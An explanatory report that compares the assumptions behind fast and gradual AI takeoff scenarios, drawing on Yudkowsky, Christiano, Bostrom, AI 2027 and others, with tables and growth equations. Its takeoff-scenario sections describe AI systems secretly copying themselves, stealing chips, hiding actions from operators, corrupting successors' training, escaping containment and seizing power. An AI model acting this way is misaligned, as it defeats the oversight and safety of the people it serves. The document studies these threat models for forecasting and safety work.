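# The assumptions behind fast and gradual AI takeoff: how many each scenario needs and how well they are supported

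## What fast and gradual takeoff mean, and what counts as an assumption

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human-level ability to AI far beyond it. None has happened yet, so every estimate of its speed rests on assumptions about how much extra researchers speed up research, how much computing power their experiments need, which tasks are hard to automate, and what governments do in the meantime. People who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a gradual one accuse each other of assuming more. The terms need defining before anyone can judge that accusation, because writers have used "fast" and "slow" to mean quite different things.

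### Origins

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

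This argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to build. If every improvement were half the size of the last and took just as long, progress would level off rather than explode. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, later built on Good's paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He framed the question in terms of growth rates, asking how much a mind gains when it reinvests its intelligence in improving itself.

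In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. A decade later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano became the main defender of gradual takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, though he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### Duration and continuity

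In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists the ranges as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Neither the start nor the end point is easy to recognise, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, calls the criteria for a takeoff having occurred "generally ambiguous".

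*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) instead classifies takeoffs by the order of two doublings in world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent now, so even in a "slow" takeoff the economy grows about six times as fast as today's and is still speeding up. Christiano expects the four-year doubling to come first because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, and a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would already transform the world.

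Much of what Christiano calls slow takeoff would therefore count as moderate by Bostrom's definition. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* describes years of misreading the phrase as a takeoff that takes more calendar time. It points out that a smooth takeoff may well be quicker, since AI then contributes to AI development all the way up. A commenter there gives an example in which larger training runs are all it takes, transformative AI needs 3×10³³ computing operations, and superintelligence needs 10³⁴. Progress would be continuous, but the two could still arrive a year apart. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose face is gradual and continuous at every millimetre but still very steep.

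In a written exchange with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that smooth improvement in a technology need not bring smooth improvement in its effects. His counterexample was the nuclear pile, where a slight change in design can raise the average number of further neutrons each neutron produces from 0.999 to 1.001. At 0.999 the chain reaction dies away, while at 1.001 it keeps growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth to stay on trend until AI ended the world more or less at once.

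There is also a position further out than Christiano's. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey from the research organisation RAND, describe a "persistent bottleneck" view on which a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from AI that is genuinely superintelligent. Set out by duration and continuity, the positions look like this:

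| Duration | Continuous progress | A sudden jump above trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to days (Bostrom's "fast") | Possible in principle: growth steepens without a break | Yudkowsky's "hard" takeoff |
| Months to years (Bostrom's "moderate") | Christiano's "slow" takeoff | One late insight, then months of rapid improvement |
| Decades or more (Bostrom's "slow") | The persistent-bottleneck view in Sarma and colleagues | A breakthrough, then a long stall |

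In this report, a fast takeoff is one in which AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include academics and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, defines an intelligence explosion the same way. A gradual takeoff spreads over many years, without such compression and with effects visible in the economy along the way. Continuous progress means only that progress never jumps suddenly above trend. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is continuous in this sense and may well end in a fast one; the wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists it as including an intelligence explosion.

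A low probability of a fast takeoff does not imply a high probability of a gradual one, because there are other possibilities. A takeoff might last two or three years with a milder speed-up, or it might never happen. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, suspects on the blog Planned Obsolescence that most people who are sceptical of extreme AI risk expect no takeoff, and think automated science would speed research up modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

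Sarma and colleagues distinguish takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which those capabilities change the economy. Capabilities could improve quickly inside a laboratory while output, wages and prices outside it hardly changed.

### The feedback loop and the four frictions

AI that does AI research would drive a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues describe a two-step loop. AI systems get better and faster at AI research and development (R&D), which enlarges the effective research workforce. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

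*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three forms of the loop, which can run through software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop is the fastest, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. A software-driven intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff that comes from better software alone, while the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed.

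Weaker loops of this kind already exist without exploding. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. These loops differ from an explosive one in how much of the work the improved tool does. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making internet search 10 percent faster. If its staff spend 0.5 percent of their hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its working time and makes its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast, too small a gain to notice. If the same 10 percent gain applied to everything the staff did, they would become nearly 10 percent more productive and start the next round of improvements at that higher productivity. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work mainly drives its further improvement.

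The workforce beyond that point could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. In tests on research tasks of up to eight hours, models used about 500,000 tokens per run. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if we allow for a factor of ten error either way. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate holds only if AI at the level of an expert researcher needs about as much computing power to run as present systems do.

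In Bostrom's formula, a system's rate of improvement equals the effort going into making it smarter (optimisation power) divided by its resistance to that effort (recalcitrance). The feedback loop increases the effort. Chan and colleagues name at least four frictions that slow improvement.

Returns diminish because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour. Extra researchers also duplicate each other's work, and some problems can't be split into parts and worked on in parallel. Whether the loop overcomes these effects depends on a ratio, r, that is central to the growth models.

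Computing power and data are the next constraints. Twenty million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on existing chips. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs to be informative, the limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion cannot happen, but Chan and colleagues consider it unsettled whether experiments must grow this way. Data is less of a constraint in mathematics and coding, where models can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, than in biology, where results are slow and expensive to obtain.

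Tasks that resist automation can also limit how much AI speeds up a project. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, the project would go only ten times faster, however good the AI became. Chan and colleagues report that Davidson and colleagues found, in a model with both software and hardware, that fast enough automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation.

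Some steps take time however many people work on them. A training run can last three months or more, and a developer whose runs take three months can fit at most four successive runs into a year. Developers may be able to get round this limit, for example by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but it is unclear how much such methods would help.

A single friction can prevent a fast takeoff if it is strong enough, but a gradual takeoff also requires progress to continue for years and its results to reach the economy. Yudkowsky made this argument against Christiano, criticizing "all the extra burdensome assumptions" behind the economic test. He argued that AI of middling power would have to get past regulators and reluctant firms on a massive scale, then double world output over four years in which nobody built anything much better. Christiano thinks those who predict a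 fast takeoff must explain why slightly weaker AI would be so much less useful than the AI that follows it.

### What an assumption is

An assumption is a claim that a scenario needs but does not establish. Counting assumptions requires separating them from an argument's definitions and conclusions. *Superintelligence 6* restates Bostrom's case for a fairly quick takeoff as ten numbered lines, of which one is a definition (the formula above), three are conclusions from earlier lines, and six are assumptions. Counting all ten lines would overstate how much the case assumes, but counting only what Bostrom wrote down would understate it, because some of the lines are not explicit in his chapter. One line with no page reference is that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

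Assumptions about takeoff fall into three groups. Some are about structure, meaning what affects what, such as that better AI feeds back into AI research or that software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. Others are about quantities, such as how steeply returns diminish or how much an expert-level system costs to run. A third group is about background conditions, such as no major war, no deliberate pause and continued investment. A single forecast can contain all three. The commenter who supplied the training-run example does not expect world output to grow by something like 25 percent a year before AI is far beyond human level. That forecast assumes that advanced AI arrives soon (a quantity), that the explosion runs on software alone (structure) and that the relevant actors do not deliberately slow down (a background condition).

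The distinction matters because each kind of assumption needs different evidence. Measurement can narrow the range of a quantity, while assessing a structural claim requires knowledge of how research works inside the companies. Background conditions are partly choices, so a forecast that takes them for granted doesn't cover what happens if governments choose otherwise. Both scenarios also share many of these conditions. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would disrupt both forecasts, and to the extent that it affected them equally, it would give no reason to prefer one.

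The probability that several assumptions all hold is never higher than the probability of any one of them. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.8 to AI taking over all of AI research by a certain date and, if that happens, 0.5 to progress then accelerating sharply. The probability of both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A further requirement cannot raise that figure, and how much it lowers it, if at all, depends on how the claims are related and how finely one divides them. The rule compares a scenario only with its own parts, so it cannot show which of two scenarios with different assumptions is more probable.

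### Why the comparison matters

Fast and gradual takeoffs call for different preparation. If years of progress may arrive within months, most of it has to be done beforehand. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, they argue, these would come too late if governments waited for the capabilities to appear. They want governments to first find out how far companies have automated their own research, since the relevant systems would be used inside those companies before anyone outside saw them.

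A gradual takeoff leaves more time to watch and correct course. For this scenario, Sarma and colleagues suggest building capacity steadily and monitoring key indicators. If slow adoption is expected to limit the pace, they suggest labour policy that responds to effects as they appear. Under a fast takeoff, the same policy would be responding to an economy that had not yet changed.

Underestimating the speed of takeoff could do more harm than overestimating it. A government that expects takeoff to last decades may have no chance to change course if it lasts only months. If the government prepares for a fast takeoff and gets a gradual one, it has spent money and perhaps held back useful technology. A fast takeoff can therefore deserve preparation even at a fairly low probability, though how low is debatable.

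Technological change could be fast even without a software loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly a century's progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, even if AI does not improve itself and computing power stops growing. In Cotra's "slow" takeoff, the world also becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated. Cotra argues for slowing AI down because, at that pace, a delay would give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives.

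## What the written scenarios assume

A long scenario with dates and named milestones can seem to assume more than a short essay simply because it spells out more. A fair comparison counts the assumptions in both the same way, stated or unstated, with each one being a single claim about one input to AI research, one source of delay or one group's response. It leaves out conditions that every scenario shares.

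### A single self-improving system

In the oldest fast scenario, one AI system crosses a threshold of ability and outgrows every rival within days or hours. Yudkowsky's main evidence that such a threshold exists is the human brain. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of humans' brain machinery but less than a tenth of their effect on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have been enough to make metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics possible, none of which our ancestors needed to survive. AI developers who came across a similar design could also make the brain 100 times as large by adding 100 times as many chips, which evolution could not do.

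Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Traits that are not being selected for can change abruptly, but developers work directly on making AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise more evenly. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution and AI development differ but denies that this makes smooth progress the default.

The scenario openly assumes that a small improvement is enough to reach a highly general design, and that the design gets much better with scale. Yudkowsky sketches a case in which a developer sets a promising system to redesign itself and gives it ten times as much computing time. The result is a version that secretly copies itself elsewhere and steals chips for further experiments. In its details, the sketch also assumes that the extra chips are available at short notice, that each redesign takes little time to train and test, and that no other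 developer is at the same stage. Yudkowsky offers the sketch as one possibility among several, so the scenario may not need all of these details. But a takeoff within days requires short design cycles, and a single winner requires a lead over other developers.

A fast takeoff does not require a feedback loop. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay about a future kind of AI quite unlike today's language models, suggests that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work would take it from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence. The essay contrasts this with *AI 2027*, in which crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. With so little work left, the jump would be sudden even if the AI never improved itself. This scenario instead assumes that this undiscovered kind of AI exists and that nearly all the difficulty lies in the work before it starts to look promising.

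### The circularity charge

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives five reasons why AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it within hours or days. Critics call the case circular, because they think each reason persuades only someone who already expects some part of the process to be fast:

- One weak component may hold back an otherwise capable system, so that overall ability leaps once that component is good enough. Critics reply that the leap takes days only if the weak component itself improves in days.
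- The gap between the least and the most intelligent humans may be small on the full scale of possible intelligence. But a short distance on that scale could still take years of research to cross.
- An AI that has read very little could quickly absorb a vast amount of text. Someone must first build an AI able to learn that much from reading, though, and critics think this is the slow part.
- A system could spread onto many more chips. Critics doubt that developers would leave a promising design on weak hardware until it was nearly finished.
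- A single missing insight may be all that holds AI back. Critics find this implausible, given how slowly and steadily AI research has advanced.

The best reply is that overall ability can rise much faster than any of its parts. Suppose an automated researcher has to complete 100 steps in a row without an error to finish a project. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it finishes fewer than 1 project in 100. At 99 percent it finishes about 37, and at 99.9 percent about 90. A gain of about five percentage points in per-step accuracy therefore takes the system from almost always failing to usually succeeding, even if that gain comes slowly.

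However, the example gives no duration. If reliability takes ten years to rise from 95 to 99.9 percent, the whole improvement takes ten years too. Bostrom's reasons explain how a takeoff could be steep, but we need a separate estimate to show that it would be short. It would therefore be fairer to call his argument incomplete than circular.

The same critics point out that experiments, factories and legal permits take time. These delays affect how soon a superintelligent system could acquire weapons or industry. They do much less to stop AI ability from rising within months inside a company's data centres, because most of the experiments needed to improve AI run on computers.

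### A software-driven intelligence explosion

Later versions of the fast scenario estimate how long takeoff would take, starting from the pace of research done by people. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI can do all of AI research, the much larger workforce would make progress far faster than it is today. This speedup would happen once, and progress would keep accelerating afterward only if each software improvement enlarged the workforce by more than enough to make up for the growing difficulty of the next improvement. Eth and Davidson think it probably would, because AI software seems to have improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

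They say that limited computing power for experiments and the time it takes to train each new generation could still prevent an explosion. More efficient algorithms might ease both obstacles by reducing the computation that experiments and training runs need. The scenario therefore has four main assumptions: AI research is almost completely automated, returns are high enough to outweigh diminishing returns, there is enough computing power for experiments, and neither training time nor tasks that only people can do impose a hard limit.

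The numerical estimates rest on further assumptions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers by assuming that they use all of the company's computing power for running models, which leaves none for paying customers. This matters little, because a tenth of that computing power would still support two million researchers. A more important assumption is that a gain in a model's capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. If one brilliant researcher can achieve what any number of mediocre ones cannot, capability gains are worth more than this, and their model's estimate of the acceleration is too low.

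The explosion must also last long enough to produce superintelligence. Chan and colleagues note that returns to research effort will eventually fall too low to sustain acceleration, because software will reach physical and computational limits. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. If the limits were close, progress could speed up sharply and then level off well short of superintelligence.

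### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the software-driven explosion through a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. By mid-2027, OpenBrain has automated most of its research and is improving its algorithms ten times as fast as it could without AI. Superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the estimates behind the story. Their first milestone is a "superhuman coder". Using 5 percent of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 copies of this AI for every human researcher, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. For each later milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people alone would need to reach it on the same hardware, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

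By the forecast's median estimates, people alone would probably need about 4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, 19 more to build an AI vastly better than any human researcher, and another 95 to build one vastly better than people at every cognitive task. In the forecast, these 118 years shrink to about one because AI multiplies the pace of software progress by 5 at the start, and by 25, 250 and finally 2,000 as the later milestones arrive.

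The argument for a fast takeoff depends mostly on these multipliers. If AI never sped up progress more than fivefold, the same 118 years of work would take about 24, and takeoff would be gradual. The multiplier of 5 already allows for bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder speeds up coding about 100-fold, but people still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. The larger multipliers require AI to choose and interpret the experiments too, and to learn much more from each one.

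The forecast also assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Its final step requires AI that excels at AI research to become superhuman in every other field, including those where it can't test ideas quickly on a computer. Holding the computing power for training fixed makes the forecast more cautious, since extra chips could only speed up progress.

The forecast is much less certain than the story. Its 80 percent interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, which leaves a real chance of a gradual takeoff. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland warned that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

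### Christiano's continuous acceleration

Christiano argues that financial incentives will make change gradual. Suppose someone could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been profitable to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, and earn six months of enormous profits. The transformation would therefore begin before the AI able to take over the world arrived.

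Christiano's argument for gradual takeoff requires slightly weaker AI to be nearly as useful as the AI that comes after it. Yudkowsky objects that Christiano takes this for granted, much as Bostrom's critics say he takes a fast takeoff for granted. Yudkowsky can think of no earlier company that had 95 percent of Amazon's ideas and reached a tenth of its market value (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Partial ability can even be worthless. For example, an AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave, while one that can hide everything is free to misbehave.

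Christiano's argument also depends on people putting the weaker AI to use quickly. Christiano concedes that current AI is slow to deploy, but expects very powerful AI to be deployed quickly, so AI in between should take an intermediate amount of time to deploy. Yudkowsky doubts that better technology shortens the delays that matter. For example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining wait is bureaucratic.

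Christiano argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, but he leaves his assumption about the time between them unstated. Yudkowsky agrees about the order but points out that the gap could be five days as easily as five years. World output has time for a four-year doubling only if the gap lasts years and no feedback loop takes off during it.

### Economic bottlenecks

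A takeoff lasting decades requires progress to stay slow even while AI helps with it. Ege Erdil, an economist of AI, and several colleagues defend this scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, whose author co-wrote *AI 2027*, attributes the slow pace to two kinds of bottleneck. Limits on computing power and other inputs slow AI progress itself, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories slow the spread of automation. In this scenario, AI improves a little and automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the extra chips help it improve a little further.

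The gradual scenario needs both kinds of bottleneck. A slow-changing economy alone could still allow a fast takeoff inside a laboratory. If AI research were the only bottleneck, each improvement would spread through the economy quickly, and new chips would arrive sooner than the scenario assumes.

Defenders of the bottleneck view must also assume that AI won't find ways around the shortage of chips, however good it becomes at research. *AI 2027* disputes this, arguing that smarter researchers get more out of the same computing power. Whether they could do so fast enough depends on how much research relies on large experiments.

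### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They describe three stages, each with its own speed limits: inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work to suit the motors.

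The need for safety slows progress further. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and within hours it could beat any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars gather better data, but their development has taken more than two decades because each expansion onto real roads had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such loops to run separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, because much of what workers know has never been written down.

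They expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, but their argument for slow economic change doesn't depend on this. They write that the argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption assumes that AI does little to speed up its own adoption. An AI that could rewrite a firm's software, reorganise its workflows and train its staff would shorten the delays they describe. The argument also fits AI companies poorly, because they can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers or, in most cases, regulators. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore not prevent rapid progress at these companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI confined to a laboratory changes little outside it, but this would not settle how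 fast AI itself progresses.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a sudden jump in AI ability. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over more of these roles, they depend on people less. Firms and states that keep slower and more expensive humans in charge are also at a disadvantage against their competitors.

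"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, assumes that AI spreads through most of the economy and that rivals are so close that any who held back would fall behind. It also assumes that institutions fail to repair the damage, even though it builds up visibly over years. The scenario tacitly requires that no faster takeoff happens first, since an intelligence explosion within months would decide the outcome before people had gradually lost much of their influence.

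### Where the gradual scenarios disagree

Gradual scenarios make contradictory assumptions about how fast AI will be adopted. Christiano's assumes that firms and regulators accept AI within a few years, since world output can't double in four years otherwise, while Narayanan and Kapoor's assumes that they take decades. Someone who finds both scenarios plausible cannot add their probabilities as if they supported the same forecast, because evidence of rapid adoption would make Christiano's more likely and Narayanan and Kapoor's less likely.

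Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption will be slow, at least until an AI appears that can bypass regulators and reluctant firms. Slow adoption is therefore as consistent with a sudden takeoff as with a gradual one. On its own, it helps us predict how much warning we would see in the economy, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI would improve.

Gradual scenarios also tend to assume, usually implicitly, that competition spreads the gains. Christiano's argument about profits depends on developers selling useful AI as soon as they have it. If a company kept its best systems for its own research, it could pull ahead while customers saw only weaker ones, and the economic signs of takeoff would come late. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the danger of concentrated power and want policy to prevent it, so they treat the spread of AI partly as a goal, not just an assumption.

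### Extra assumptions about losing control

A fast takeoff doesn't have to end with people losing control. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings for *AI 2027* from roughly the same premises, a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. Chan and colleagues also explain loss of control separately from the takeoff itself. In their account, as people do less of the research, they lose the chance, and eventually the expertise, to notice faults. AI systems with unintended goals could then corrupt the training of their successors or break out of the environments meant to contain them. But automated research could also improve safety methods.

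The normal-technology view's claims about speed are likewise separate from its other claims. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of the view's theses. Two concern speed, holding that AI will spread slowly and that strict limits hold back AI progress. Another is that superintelligence is close to meaningless or impossible, and the other three are about how to control AI and which risks deserve attention. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the view's proponents say they use different arguments for slow effects on jobs and for resilience to misuse. They acknowledge that many readers accept their economics but not their views on safety.

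Seven takeover stories that AI safety researchers were discussing in 2021 show how the extra assumptions change with takeoff speed. Two are fast, meaning that AI ability jumps suddenly. In one, a single system becomes superintelligent and seizes power. In the other, Andrew Critch's "Flash economy", several systems do so within months. The remaining five unfold over years and include Christiano's two-part "What failure looks like" and Critch's "Production Web", in which automated companies gradually consume the resources people need to live.

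In the single-system story, AI has to take power from almost nothing, against people who would resist if they could. The story assumes little about society beyond the decision to build the system, because nobody has time to react afterwards. In the slow stories, AI needs less ability to take over, because it already runs factories and infrastructure by the time people object. In the first part of "What failure looks like", people hand over control bit by bit, so AI never has to seize it. But the slow stories need a reason why companies and governments keep deploying AI for years while signs of trouble accumulate. The reason is usually competition, which has to be stronger when the damage is more visible. Production Web therefore requires stronger competition than the first part of "What failure looks like", where few disasters come to light. The second part also requires strong competition,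 because deployment continues even as disasters escalate.

The gradual scenarios also assume that AI's faults are moderately easy to patch. Repairs must work for long enough to build confidence, then fail on more capable systems. No catastrophe would follow if repairs always worked, and a series of accidents would probably persuade people to stop development if they never did. The fast scenarios don't need this assumption because a sudden takeoff leaves no time for repeated repairs.

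Historical analogies give mixed evidence on whether competition would be strong enough. Governments have held back from using nuclear weapons in some wars where doing so might have given them a temporary advantage, which suggests that obvious danger can restrain rivals. But the world kept burning fossil fuels after early evidence of climate change, because the benefits were immediate while the harms came later and fell largely on others. AI would be more like fossil fuels if its harms were delayed and hard to trace.

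Not every story fits the pattern. In one slow story, a single project gains a lasting lead and defeats both humanity and rival AI systems. That story therefore requires far more capable AI than the other slow ones. "Flash economy" is fast but has no single winner, so the crucial breakthroughs must leak or spread between companies within months.

### The scenarios side by side

In the table, "needed" means the scenario fails without the assumption. "Helpful" means the assumption makes the scenario more likely or supplies one of several ways to reach it, and a dash means the scenario doesn't need it. The marks are judgements based on the texts, and the column for *AI 2027* follows its race ending.

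| Assumption | Single system | Software explosion | *AI 2027* | Christiano | Normal technology | Economic bottlenecks | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **About speed** | | | | | | | |
| AI does nearly all AI research | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Helpful | – | – | – |
| AI speeds up research faster than ideas get harder to find | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Helpful | – | – | – |
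| Software keeps improving on roughly the same chips | Helpful | Needed | Needed | – | – | – | – |
| Training time and tasks left to people do not cap the pace | Needed | Needed | Needed | – | – | – | – |
| One late advance completes an otherwise ready system | Helpful | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| One developer leads by months or more | Needed | – | Helpful | – | – | – | – |
| Slightly weaker AI is nearly as useful | – | – | – | Needed | – | Helpful | Helpful |
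| Firms and regulators let AI into most of the economy | – | – | – | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Adoption takes decades even with AI's help | Helpful | – | – | – | Needed | Needed | – |
| Bottlenecks keep limiting AI research | – | – | – | Helpful | Helpful | Needed | Helpful |
| No software loop explodes before AI has changed the economy | – | – | – | Needed | Helpful | Needed | Needed |
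| Several developers stay in close competition | – | – | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | – | Needed |
| **About control** | | | | | | | |
| AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend | Needed | – | Needed | – | – | – | Helpful |
| People fail to correct course in time | Needed | – | Needed | – | – | – | Needed |
| AI can take power against resistance | Needed | – | Needed | – | – | – | – |
| Competition keeps people deploying AI despite warnings | – | – | Helpful | – | – | – | Needed |
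| Existing institutions keep people in control | – | – | – | – | Needed | – | – |
| **Needed for speed** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **Needed in total** | 5 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The count for the single-system scenario is too low because the scenario also needs at least one of its routes to work. It needs three assumptions about speed if that route is a late advance, and five if it is self-improvement. The other two fast scenarios need four each, and the gradual ones need two to four. The scenarios differ more in their total number of assumptions, mainly because the single-system scenario and the race ending of *AI 2027* include a violent loss of control that most of the gradual scenarios leave out.

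The way the rows divide the claims could produce gaps of this size. Separate rows for training time and for tasks left to people would add one to every fast scenario's count. Splitting the research bottlenecks into computing power, data and hard tasks would add two to the count for the economic-bottleneck view. That view also gets two marks for closely related claims, since persistent bottlenecks are one of the main reasons a software loop might not explode.

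The fast and gradual scenarios both depend on the strength of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. The software explosion and *AI 2027* require AI to speed up research faster than ideas get harder to find. Christiano's scenario, the bottleneck view and gradual disempowerment require the loop to stay below that threshold, at least until AI has changed the economy. Good evidence about the loop's strength would therefore bear on five of the seven scenarios.

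## What growth models show

Most models of AI takeoff start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general, in which research effort grows while new ideas get harder to find. The equation reduces the strength of the feedback loop to one number, with a threshold at 1. Later models add factors it leaves out, such as chip factories, the time each round of improvement takes and the difficulty of coordinating a million researchers.

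### The standard model

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured as efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. Let E stand for research effort. The model is then:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is how much A rises per unit of time. The exponent λ (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

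growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays fixed, A rises while E does not, so the growth rate falls. Steady progress requires a growing workforce.

Full automation changes this because the researchers are then software themselves. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E, and leaving out the fixed stock of chips, gives:

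growth rate ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates with no extra people or chips. If r equals 1, software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. If r is less than 1, progress slows down.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling of A takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take less than six months. If λ is instead 0.4 and β is 0.6, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, so the same improvement takes about 20 months.

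Even the slower case is quick by present standards. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that efficiency has been tripling every year, and at that rate a thousandfold improvement takes more than six years. The slower case takes 20 months, which is arguably a fast takeoff even though progress slows down throughout. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up after automation, but not how fast it is at the start. A gradual outcome in this model therefore requires an r below 1 and also that either millions of automated researchers raise the initial pace only modestly or humans still have to do some research tasks.

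The fast outcome requires λ and β to stay near their present values while software improves a thousandfold. Most historical estimates of r are above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those values and nothing else slowed progress, after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today.

These estimates come from a property of the equation. When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software has improved faster than effort has grown, r is above 1.

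*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines r differently, as the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is the power of A in the equation for dA/dt after full automation. This exponent and the ratio λ/β both have their threshold at 1, but their values differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5 but the exponent is only 1.1, and progress accelerates more slowly. Two papers can therefore report different values of r for the same forecast, and the same λ/β can correspond to different speeds.

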